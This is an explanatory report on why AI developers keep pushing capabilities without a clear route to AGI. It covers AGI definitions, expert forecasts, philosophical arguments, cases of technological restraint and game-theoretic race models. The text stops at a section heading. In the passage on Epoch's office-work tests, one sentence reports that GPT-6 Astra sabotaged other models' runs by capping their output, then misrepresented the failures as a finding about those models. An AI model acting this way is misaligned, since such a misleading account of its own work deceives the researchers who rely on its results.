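# Why developers keep advancing AI without a clear path to artificial general intelligence

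## The question and the terms it needs

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Several of the largest AI companies say it is their goal, though researchers disagree on whether, when and how anyone will reach it. The companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI systems and data centres. Would they keep making AI more capable if AGI were out of reach, or if nobody knew how to build it, and if so, why?

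The frontier is the set of the most capable AI systems at a given time. Developers are the organisations that train systems at or near the frontier, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Capabilities are what a system can do, as distinct from how safe it is or how many people use it. A company could stop advancing capabilities and still earn money for a while by selling its existing models, running them more cheaply or building better products around them, so demand for AI doesn't by itself explain why developers keep advancing the frontier. Some developers also aim past AGI at superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people across the same range of work.

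### What counts as AGI

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that another writer, Gubrud, had already used it, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). An early definition covered anything a person can do, including making coffee or fixing a car, according to *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (Science News, 2025). When robotics fell behind, most of the field limited the definition to tasks done at a computer, and some later limited it further to most of the "economically valuable" ones.

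Current definitions of AGI differ in what they measure. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scores models on ten abilities, such as reasoning and memory, drawn from the psychology of human intelligence. A system could meet that standard and still fall short of OpenAI's, because most well-educated adults can't do most skilled jobs. Another system might do most paid work well but fail the 2025 test because of poor long-term memory, which was the worst gap the paper found in that year's models.

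The Forecasting Research Institute's survey *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much stricter definition. It requires a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. Running the system may cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

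Developers have an interest in how AGI is defined. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each use a working definition that suits their own plans, and *Pathways to AGI* (2026) calls such definitions political instruments. Developers can also change how much they emphasize AGI. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reported that new principles from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, give AGI less prominence than the company's charter did, yet OpenAI went on releasing stronger models. This is weak evidence about motive, since rewording a mission statement is easy, but it is a reason not to assume that a developer's stated goal is its motive.

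### Five explanations

The simplest candidate is that each improvement pays for itself. A better model wins customers or does work that the last one couldn't, and the developer needs no destination beyond the next model. Customers who pay extra for the best model as soon as it appears would support this. If most were content with last year's model at a lower price, and developers kept training new ones anyway, something else would have to be behind it. (Losses alone settle little, because a firm may lose money for years while it waits for ordinary profits.)

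Rivalry between firms could also keep developers advancing. A developer that pauses may lose customers, staff and investors to one that doesn't, so it advances even when it would rather wait. This is usually called race dynamics, where each party moves faster because it expects its rivals to move fast. If rivalry drives development, a developer should speed up when a competitor closes in and slow down when the competitor falls behind. A firm that pushed just as hard with a secure lead would be evidence against this explanation.

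Governments may be in the same position towards each other. A government that fears a rival's army or economy has a reason to fund AI, or at least to leave developers alone, regardless of whether AI makes commercial sense. It would be evidence for this explanation if governments spent more and loosened rules after news of a foreign advance. The explanation would be weaker if governments provided little of the funding, or if development ran just as fast where there was no foreign rival.

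Another explanation is that AGI is a long shot worth betting on. If AGI would be worth $20 trillion to whoever built it, a 1% chance of building it has an expected value of $200 billion, and an investor might rationally pay for research that will almost certainly fail to produce it. Both numbers are invented, and this kind of reasoning can make almost any budget look sensible if the imagined prize is big enough. The explanation can still be tested, because spending driven by this bet should fall when people come to think AGI is less likely or further off.

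Finally, researchers are motivated by curiosity. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has wanted since childhood to build AI that can answer fundamental scientific questions, according to a profile summarised in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026). People who take lower pay to work on the problem, or who stay with it after the funding ends, would be evidence of this motive. Scientists who change subject to follow grants would be evidence against it. Even if curiosity explains why people choose the field, it can't explain the scale of development by itself, because someone has to pay for the large data centres.

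One decision can have several of these causes at once, and an executive may not know which matters most. We can test how much a cause matters by asking what the executive would decide without it.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Arguments about rivalry between firms or states often rest on the prisoner's dilemma, a model from game theory. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or advance. In the table, the first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, and higher is better.

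| | B holds back | B advances |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A advances | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by advancing. If B advances, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by advancing. A does better by advancing in both cases, and so does B, since the game is symmetrical. They therefore both advance and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back.

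The payoffs in the table don't depend on AGI. The 4 could be a year of extra sales, so developers can race like this without any end point. But the result depends on the order of the payoffs, which small changes can alter. If the reward for advancing alone falls from 4 to 2.5, perhaps because customers distrust a company that rushes, a developer that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too (3 against 2.5), and the problem becomes one of trust. If instead the payoff when both advance rises from 2 to 3.5, because the market grows fast enough for two, both still advance, but they are no longer in a trap, because each does better than if both had held back (3.5 against 3).

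Developers' reactions to an enforceable rule that slows all of them down can help show whether rivalry or returns drives them. Developers caught in a prisoner's dilemma should welcome such a rule, while developers who profit from each advance should resist it. The payoffs in the dilemma cover only the two developers. They leave out users, who may gain from a contest that both developers would like to end, and people who bear the risks of a careless system, who may lose from a contest that benefits both developers.

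### Three readings of "no clear path"

"No clear path to AGI" may mean that AGI is impossible, that it is possible but nobody knows how to build it, or that experts disagree. The strength of the five explanations depends on which meaning is intended.

Recent arguments that artificial general intelligence is impossible are mostly about the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) cites the 1997 "No Free Lunch" theorem, which implies that no single learning method works best on every possible problem, and so no system can be the best at everything. People aren't general in that sense either, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine that matches them. The paper argues that human ability is then the wrong standard for anything called general. That may be right, but it only concerns what such a machine should be called.

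*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed meaning, because people differ widely and nobody has settled which tasks count, how to combine them, or how much time and money people and machines may each use. This is a fair objection to loose uses of the term. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition answers much of it by specifying a percentile, a share of tasks and a cost limit. Those choices are somewhat arbitrary, but they yield a claim that can turn out true or false. Neither paper shows that machines must stay below people at any particular kind of work.

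If AGI were impossible and everybody knew it, the long-shot bet would be worth nothing. The other four explanations would mostly still hold, though a government that had feared a rival's AGI would have less to fear.

An unknown method is a different matter, because a bet on AGI can still make sense when nobody can describe how to achieve it. Not knowing the method may even be a reason to spread money over many lines of research. The uncertainty comes partly from the goal itself. Arseny Moskvichev, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science News that a goal so poorly defined leaves no roadmap for reaching it. There is also technical uncertainty. In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, most respondents doubted that scaling up existing methods would be enough to achieve AGI.

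The lack of a clear path is probably best understood as disagreement among developers. Each developer acts on its own estimate of the prospects, and the most optimistic will tend to spend the most. A sceptical firm can't ignore these rivals, because one that tries and fails to reach AGI may still produce a better product.

### How the premise stands in December 2026

The heads of the leading laboratories mostly think the path to AGI is fairly clear and short. Kanchwala reported that Hassabis told the Wall Street Journal in October that he expects AGI in two to three years, down from the three to five he gave earlier in 2026. He sets a high bar for AGI, which must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. In a proposed test, a system that knows only the science of 1911 would have to derive general relativity by itself. His company had already called AGI close in September, when it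 opened an institute to study what comes after (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Kanchwala also noted that Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, gave a similar estimate in January 2025 for AI "better than almost all humans at almost all tasks".

Others say AGI is already here. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, both made this claim about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that no generally accepted test exists. Scores can also depend heavily on the set-up. In one result the paper collected, Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, with the standard set-up and 99.9% with software that let it keep its reasoning from one step to the next. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*,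 Mollick (2026) used a modest definition, roughly an AI as good as most experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, and judged Anthropic's newest model "almost" there.

Outside panels expect a longer wait. For its latest forecast, in April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) whether most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and if so, when. The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen. Assuming it does, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of roughly 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, though multiplying medians is only approximate.

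The strict definition explains some of the gap between the panel and the laboratories, but surely not all of it, because Hassabis's own definition is also demanding. A footnote in the institute's post also words the AGI question differently from the rest of the post, as the year a commercial system exceeds top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The panel may well be underestimating the pace of progress. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it badly and AI experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. For example, panellists in the institute's own survey predicted the longest software tasks, measured by the hours a human expert needs, that AI would complete 80% of the time by the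 end of 2026. The group medians fell between 3 and 4 hours, and a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey had closed. Eighteen months of steady gains make 2050 look late, although they can't show whether some last ability will take decades to achieve.

Evidence from ordinary office work suggests the opposite. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model got about the same background information as a new employee, then one attempt with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, the leading models met 65% of the items on the grading sheet, but Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) wrote in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every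 task if a person had handed it in. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra capped other models' output at so short a length that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented the failures as a finding about those models.

Epoch repeated the exercise in November with six newer systems, including the two models at the top of its index of AI capabilities. Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, again, none of the six met the standard for employees on any task.

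This result comes from one small, research-focused employer, so it may not carry over to other offices. The task list also slightly favors the humans. Epoch had dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually got it right, and a test that removes tasks AI can already do tends to understate AI's abilities. Epoch now partly automates that chart-making step in its daily work. Nobody at Epoch would call the model a replacement for a colleague, yet it became worth using for one more job once it could do that job well enough. The returns explanation depends on this pattern.

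These forecasts don't settle the question, because it is conditional. If Hassabis is right, the question is what else was driving the work before AGI arrived, and whether those forces would have been enough. If the median expert is right, developers face more than two decades of paying for progress without AGI. The people who run the leading developers expect AGI soon, so nobody can observe how these companies would act without that expectation. The evidence has to come from settings where the expectation is missing or where someone can vary it.

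## Arguments from principle that AI development will continue

Several writers, some of them long before today's developers existed, have argued that people will keep making machines more intelligent almost whatever happens. They reason from general claims about competition, the value of intelligence and how technology develops, so their arguments don't depend on what any chief executive expects. Most of them wanted to show that superintelligence is coming, which is a bigger claim than that AI development will continue. Parts of their reasoning hold up even if AGI never arrives.

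### Why people would keep going

The best-known version of this argument is probably *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge prepared for a NASA symposium. Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence within thirty years and thought nobody could prevent them, even if every government understood the threat and feared it. His argument has three premises.

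1. Every advance in automation gives whoever has it a competitive advantage, which may be economic, military or even artistic.
2. The advantage is so attractive that somebody will pursue it whatever laws or customs forbid.
3. No ban reaches everyone who is able to pursue it.

If all three premises hold, a ban determines who gets an advance first but can't prevent it. Vinge did not state the third premise, but his conclusion requires it.

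Every advance, even a small one, brings the advantage described in the first premise, so nobody has to aim at superintelligence or even believe in it. Vinge thought that people who worked on computer networks and interfaces were already amplifying human intelligence, mostly without recognizing it. But an advance in automation that costs more than it brings in gives its owner no advantage. Vinge called the advantage "so compelling" that bans would fail, but he did not say how large it would have to be.

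The philosopher David Chalmers reported in *The Singularity* (2010) that cadets and staff at the West Point military academy had discussed whether the US government might try to prevent human-level AI because of its risks. They agreed that it wouldn't, because holding back would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. One conversation proves little about policy, but it suggests that people whose job is to think about rivals readily assume those rivals would keep going if the US stopped.

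In his 2016 talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, the neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris based his case that AI development will continue more on the value of intelligence than on rivalry. He asked what could permanently stop progress in hardware and software, and his serious candidates were all catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an asteroid impact. He said that intelligence is either the source of everything people value or what they need to protect it. He argued that people will keep improving their machines if they can, because they want to cure cancer and understand the climate.

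All of that may be true, but the value of intelligence as a whole doesn't determine whether the next model is worth buying. A buyer compares what one more improvement would add with what it costs. Someone who values water above everything else may still not pay for another glass. Harris also offered only two options, continued progress and a permanent halt, but people could improve some kinds of machine and leave others alone. Keep the Future Human, an essay that opposes building AGI, questions whether the benefits researchers usually list, such as new medicines and materials, require AGI. If specialised systems could deliver them, the wish for cures would keep AI research going, but it wouldn't necessarily keep anyone training larger general models.

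The bluntest argument from principle is the maxim that whatever is technically possible ends up being done, which some writers call Gabor's law, after the physicist Dennis Gabor. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (El Louadi and Ben Romdhane, 2025) lists it as one of four reasons that work on AGI continues, alongside scientific progress, profit and competition. It is the weakest of the four, because being able to do something isn't a reason to do it. The maxim also gives no timeframe. It is false if it means that people do everything possible fairly soon, and no evidence could count against it if it means only that they do so eventually.

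### Motivation as a condition

Chalmers's more careful argument runs from human-level AI to AI more intelligent than any person, and then to superintelligence. He qualified every step with the words "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or AI systems from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. He assumed that anyone who can do something will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. A defeater can therefore be motivational, such as a loss of interest or prevention by law or force, or situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy or money.

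Chalmers thought motivational defeaters were the most likely kind, though he found it far from obvious that there would be any, and he wasn't sure that prevention could work indefinitely. The paper is therefore more useful as a list of what would have to go wrong for AI development to stop than as a reason to expect it to continue. Its treatment of money is thin. Chalmers expected resources to last partly because machines more intelligent than people would find new ones, which can't happen if such machines are never built. Without AGI, developers have to pay for new systems with earnings from existing ones or rely on investors' patience.

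In *The Future of Humanity* (2009), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the technological completion conjecture. It states that people will eventually gain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, as long as scientific and technological efforts "do not effectively cease". A technology is possible if it is consistent with physical law and material constraints. Bostrom argued that funding can change the order in which capabilities arrive, but that a neglected capability will still arrive eventually, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough.

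Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. Some possible technology might be too hard to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop a technology that they could, even while research in general continued. He also noted that people don't necessarily use a capability they have.

The condition in the conjecture covers science and technology as a whole, so it would still hold if every AI company closed tomorrow but physics, chip-making and other fields carried on. The conjecture would then imply that someone will resume AI development once it has become easy, perhaps a century later. It therefore does not help explain why companies pay for that development now, while it is hard.

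### Continuing and arriving

In his talk, Harris argued that people will reach superintelligence however slowly they advance, since "any progress is enough". He assumed that intelligence is information processing in a physical system, that humans are probably nowhere near its upper limit, and that "we will keep going". The first two assumptions are about whether AGI and superintelligence can exist. But people could keep improving AI forever without reaching AGI, and Harris said little about that possibility.

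Continued progress doesn't guarantee that machines will reach human-level ability, because the gains may shrink. Chalmers illustrated diminishing returns with a series in which each generation of machines improves on the last by half as much as the one before, first by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on. Ability then approaches a limit of 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × …, or about 1.21 times its starting level. If human-level ability lay 30% above the starting point, machines would keep improving without ever reaching it. Harris must therefore also assume that gains don't shrink this fast. Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, although he leaned towards thinking that gains would hold up.

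Shrinking gains needn't stop developers either. A 2.5% improvement might or might not win enough customers to cover the cost of training, so the rate of improvement, which Harris set aside, matters a great deal to whoever is paying.

Vinge also considered what would happen if machines never reached human intelligence. If neurons were far more powerful than most researchers believed, the computers of his day might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion, and a runaway might never come. In that case he expected hardware to level off in the early 2000s, because people couldn't automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. The world would have some very powerful machines and "a golden age", but also "an end of progress". No such halt came in the early 2000s, but the scenario still limits his main argument, because competition makes people want the next advance without guaranteeing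 that it is possible at a price anyone would pay.

| Argument | Reason to expect people to continue | Does the reason require AGI to be possible? | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | Each advance gives an advantage, and no ban reaches everyone | No | Advances stop paying, or a ban reaches everyone capable |
| Harris | Intelligence is extremely valuable | No, though his forecast of superintelligence does | Present systems are good enough, or specialised ones will do |
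| Chalmers | None; he makes motivation a condition | His forecast does | Lost interest, prevention, disaster or shortage |
| Bostrom | None; he assumes that research in general goes on | No; if AGI is impossible, the conjecture doesn't cover it | A possible technology stays too hard, or nobody ever develops it |

### Technologies that people held back from

The main objection to any claim that AI must advance is that people often decline to develop technologies that look worth having. The researcher Katja Grace wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Much of what people leave alone is worthless, but Grace also listed valuable technologies that people had slowed for safety or ethical reasons. US regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed about 500,000 people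 a year worldwide. Biologists organized a moratorium on early recombinant DNA experiments and then agreed on lasting guidelines. Hardly anyone in the world pursues human cloning or the genetic modification of babies, though countries apparently haven't explicitly coordinated to prevent either, and a scientist who edited babies' genes in China went to prison.

Even where nobody objects, a valuable product can take a long time to appear. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of a mould on bacteria in 1928, and nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace suspects that economic forces are "feebler than commonly thought". (She also doubts that the contest over AI is a prisoner's dilemma, since a rival's recklessness is a poor reason to race towards something that may kill both sides.)

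Many of these examples are delays, and some are only local. Fracking, also on the list, is a large business in countries that allow it. This doesn't weaken Grace's main point, that people can slow a technology down. But it means her list is evidence against Vinge and not against Bostrom's conjecture, since penicillin was eventually developed.

AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has looked at a few cases more closely. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects situations in which somebody could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because it would harm others. One is geoengineering by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) put the direct cost at $1–10 billion a year and the global benefit at $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century. A large country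 acting alone might have a net gain of around $10 billion a year.

No country had tried it by the time of that study. Before 2006, even publishing about it was taboo, and only one or two papers came out each year. Then Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 there were more than 50 a year. Researchers attempted two outdoor experiments after 2010, but neither took place. Most climate scientists opposed the idea, public funders seem to have followed their advice, and environmental groups campaigned against particular experiments. This restraint sustains itself because governments won't use the method without evidence on its risks, and opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence.

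Restraint on geoengineering may not last. Carnegie Endowment's *Geoengineering* (2025) noted that people increasingly present the technology as a possible emergency remedy. But between 2024 and 2026, legislators in many US states introduced bills to ban or strictly regulate outdoor research and use, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* (2026).

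Nuclear power differs because people had already built it. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) reports that many countries blocked or slowed it, sometimes at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Italy banned it. In the United States, safety oversight raised construction costs tenfold. Until about 1970, each doubling of capacity had cut the cost of plants by a roughly constant fraction, as usually happens with a new technology, but then costs rose. Companies that build fewer reactors learn less about building them, so limits on use also slowed development. France kept building, much as Vinge would have predicted, but costs rose there too, though more gradually. No country ended up with the cheap reactors that decades of steady construction might have produced.

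The third case is the human challenge trial, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers, for example to test a vaccine. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first challenge trial of a covid vaccine came after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual methods. Regulators and ethics boards take the blame for approving a trial that goes wrong, but rarely for refusing one that would have saved lives. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that the world passed up $1–10 trillion in value, which can only be a rough guess.

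AI Impacts looked specifically for these cases, so they aren't evidence of how common restraint is. Maas, who works on AI governance, has listed about 160 possible cases but says many need much more analysis. Some may turn out to be technologies that weren't good enough at the time, as was perhaps true of early electric cars.

### Whether AI is more tempting and harder to police

Defenders of Vinge can reply that these technologies paid less at each step than AI does, or that governments could police them more easily. Korzekwa concedes much of this. In Korzekwa's view, the biggest reason to doubt that the cases show strong resistance to temptation is uncertainty about who could have captured the gains. It isn't clear that Pfizer would have earned much more from a vaccine that came two months sooner. A small amount of geoengineering earns nothing, and even a full programme has no obvious customers,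 whereas an AI developer can charge for each better model.

The point about payoffs is right for geoengineering, and probably for editing babies' genes, where any competitive gain would take a generation to show. It applies less well to nuclear power, because a reactor brings in revenue from electricity as soon as it runs. Korzekwa estimates that the United States could save tens of billions of dollars a year by switching from coal to nuclear. New reactors became unprofitable partly because of regulation, so the low return was partly a result of restraint. The same could happen to AI if regulation or lawsuits made each new model expensive enough.

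Ease of policing is also only part of why people hold back from some technologies. It soon becomes obvious when someone is building a reactor, whereas a data centre that trains an AI may look much like one that updates a search engine, as Korzekwa points out. But a laboratory that edits embryos is far smaller than either, and scientists nearly everywhere avoid that work. Professional norms seem to have restrained them where inspectors could not. Such norms probably have less influence on AI than they had on geoengineering when that field produced one or two papers a year, because many people have already built careers in AI.

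Nuclear power made money early, but it was easy to police. Gene editing of babies is hard to police, and any profit would come late. Frontier AI has a good deal of both early private profit and work that outsiders struggle to see, a combination none of these cases has. That probably makes AI harder to hold back than any of them, at least while better models sell. This conclusion is much weaker than Vinge's because it depends on how much each improvement earns, which could fall.

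Vinge's argument also requires that "someone else" be able to do the work. *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that few places are, because innovation requires educated people, capital, the rule of law and the prospect of profit, and it seldom comes to countries that flout international norms. Copying a finished technology is much easier, so governments have a better chance of preventing an invention than of containing one. This is a good answer to the fear that a ban among all the leading countries would hand AI to an outlaw state, but it is weak if only the United States holds back, because China has most of what the work requires.

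The premise about rivals can also come true because people believe it. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does "has real consequences". If enough developers keep building because they are sure a rival will build the next system anyway, they make that belief true for one another.

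## Formal models: one prize at the end, or a return on every step

Vinge's argument holds only while each advance is profitable. Economists have formalized this condition in models that predict different effects on spending when AGI looks unlikely. In a prize model, firms earn a return only by reaching the final goal, so they spend less as it becomes less likely. In a flow-profit model, there is no final goal and every rise in capability changes earnings immediately, so doubts about AGI don't affect spending.

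### Racing for a prize

Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modeled a race in which each firm invests once and finishes at a random date, which is likely to be earlier if it invests more. The first firm to finish takes the prize and the others get nothing. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the firms' combined success rate. If three firms each succeed at a rate of 0.1 a year and a fourth at 0.2, the fourth wins with a probability of 0.2/0.5, or 40%, and the average wait for a winner is two years.

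If returns to investment diminish throughout, each firm in Loury's model expects a profit however many firms compete, though that profit shrinks towards zero as their number grows. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, possibly beyond what is best for society. Commercial competition can therefore produce too much research even without government involvement.

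A simple contest model shows how spending depends on the odds. Suppose n equal firms compete for a prize with expected value V, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. Each firm spends more until another dollar adds only a dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when each spends V(n − 1)/n².

Suppose AGI would be worth $1 trillion to the winner and has a 10% chance of being possible, so the expected prize, V, is $100 billion. Each of four rivals then spends 3/16 of V, or $18.75 billion. If the chance falls to 1%, each spends about $1.9 billion.

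| Rivals | Each spends at 10% | Total at 10% | Each spends at 1% | Total at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 billion | $50 billion | $2.5 billion | $5 billion |
| 4 | $18.75 billion | $75 billion | $1.9 billion | $7.5 billion |
| 10 | $9 billion | $90 billion | $0.9 billion | $9 billion |

Adding rivals can't make up for a low chance of AGI in this contest. Going from two rivals to ten raises total spending by 80%, but the total never exceeds V, which falls in proportion to the chance of AGI. Some firms would also leave as that chance fell. Each expects a profit of V/n², so if it cost $1 billion to enter, ten firms could break even at a 10% chance of AGI, but only three could at 1%.

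The economist Reinganum objected that firms in the early patent-race models choose their investment only once, whereas a reasonable model must let them adjust as they learn. The adjustment is large when the prize may not exist. Suppose four firms initially put the chance that AGI is possible at 10%, and that if it is possible, their combined success rate is 0.5 a year. After four years without success, their estimate falls to about 1.5% by Bayes' rule, and each firm's spending under the contest formula falls from $18.75 billion to about $2.8 billion. A race for a doubtful prize should therefore fade on its own, unless progress along the way persuades the firms that the prize is real.

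### Racing to the precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, applied the idea of a prize to AI. In their model, n teams race to build the first true AI, which they assume will be very powerful. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

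A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means ability matters much more than corner-cutting.

The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more than losing. But the team wins with probability 1/n, and if it does, the risk of disaster is now higher by ε. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if that is more than 1. Teams are less careful when there are more of them, when enmity is greater, or when ability plays a smaller role.

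If each team knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), again up to a maximum of 1, so weak teams take the biggest risks. If everyone knows everything, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level depends on its lead over the second. A narrow lead makes it careless. With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
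|---|---|---|
| Nothing about anyone's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Every team's capability | 41.7% | 67.2% |

Information increases the risk because some teams learn that cutting corners could decide the race. In this model, the risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, not even their own, but either of the other two cases can be riskier than the other. With two teams and both e and μ at 0.5, the risk is 78% when teams know only their own capability and 67% when they know everyone's.

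Adding teams doesn't always increase the risk of disaster. When teams know only their own capability, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many competitors. At e = 0.5 and μ = 4, the risk falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

The paper is often a good guide to why competing teams neglect safety, but it does little to explain why they compete. In its model, teams don't choose whether to race or how much to spend, and one of them always builds the AI. If the AI had only a 1% chance of being possible, the expected gains and losses from a team's choice would all shrink by the same factor, so the team would choose the same safety level.

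*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a newer prize model, in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

Dziuda explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had taken part, so it may as well try to win. This could explain why executives warn about AGI while spending billions on it. But the argument only works if somebody can build AGI. If nobody can, firms have no catastrophe to fear from a rival's AGI and no prize to win. The model also assumes that firms believe being first is enormously valuable, which is the belief in doubt here.

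### A return on every step

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms in a race with no finish line, and its equations don't include AGI. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability A is the sum of its past progress. Firm i's profit per year is exp(αA_i − βA_j), where j is the rival and α is greater than β. With α = 0.10 and β = 0.06, a year of racing raises a firm's profit by about 10% and lowers its rival's by about 6%. If both race, both profits grow by about 4% a year.

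A safety threshold, which could represent the state of safety research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no risk while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. When that firm is above it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits occurs at a yearly rate λ, the hazard, which may rise with the firm's distance above the threshold. Pacing means advancing at speed g, exactly along the threshold.

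Suppose g = 0.5, the firms discount future profits at r = 0.08 a year, and λ is constant above the threshold. The firms start level with each other and with safety. If both pace, profits grow by g(α − β), or 2% a year, and each firm is worth 1/(0.08 − 0.02) = 16.7 times its present annual profit. If both race, profits grow by 4% a year but a disaster may end them, so each firm is worth 1/(0.04 + λ) times its present annual profit. The two values are equal at λ = 0.02, so pacing is better for both firms only if the danger is more than 2% a year.

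To study whether firms will actually pace, Fudenberg and Koh mostly look at equilibria in which each firm's choice depends only on current capabilities and the current safety threshold. With a constant hazard, the boundaries are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.02 and 0.05 here.

| Hazard λ | Worth of racing together (pacing is worth 16.7) | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 16.7 to 25 | Racing, but not permanent pacing |
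| 0.02 to 0.05 | 11.1 to 16.7 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above 0.05 | Below 11.1 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

In the middle range, both firms prefer pacing (or are indifferent, at exactly 0.02), but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too. They can avoid this if each threatens to race forever once the other breaks the agreed pace. In the top range, the danger is so great that a firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never slows. Faster progress in safety lowers both boundaries because firms then give up less growth by pacing. At g = 0.75, the boundaries fall to 0.01 and 0.025.

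Permanent pacing is impossible in the low-danger range, but Fudenberg and Koh's theorem doesn't rule out temporary slowdowns. They prove that racing can be the only possible outcome, even if firms can respond to everything that has happened so far. However, the proof requires r + λ to exceed (α² + β²)/(α − β), which is 0.34 with these numbers, and r + λ is at most 0.10 in the low-danger range.

Even under pacing, a firm that is behind races to catch up, and the leader may wait for it. But if safety is too far behind, the leader keeps racing and never waits. An observer who saw the lagging firm speed up could easily mistake a stable, restrained industry for an all-out race.

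### When a race is a trap

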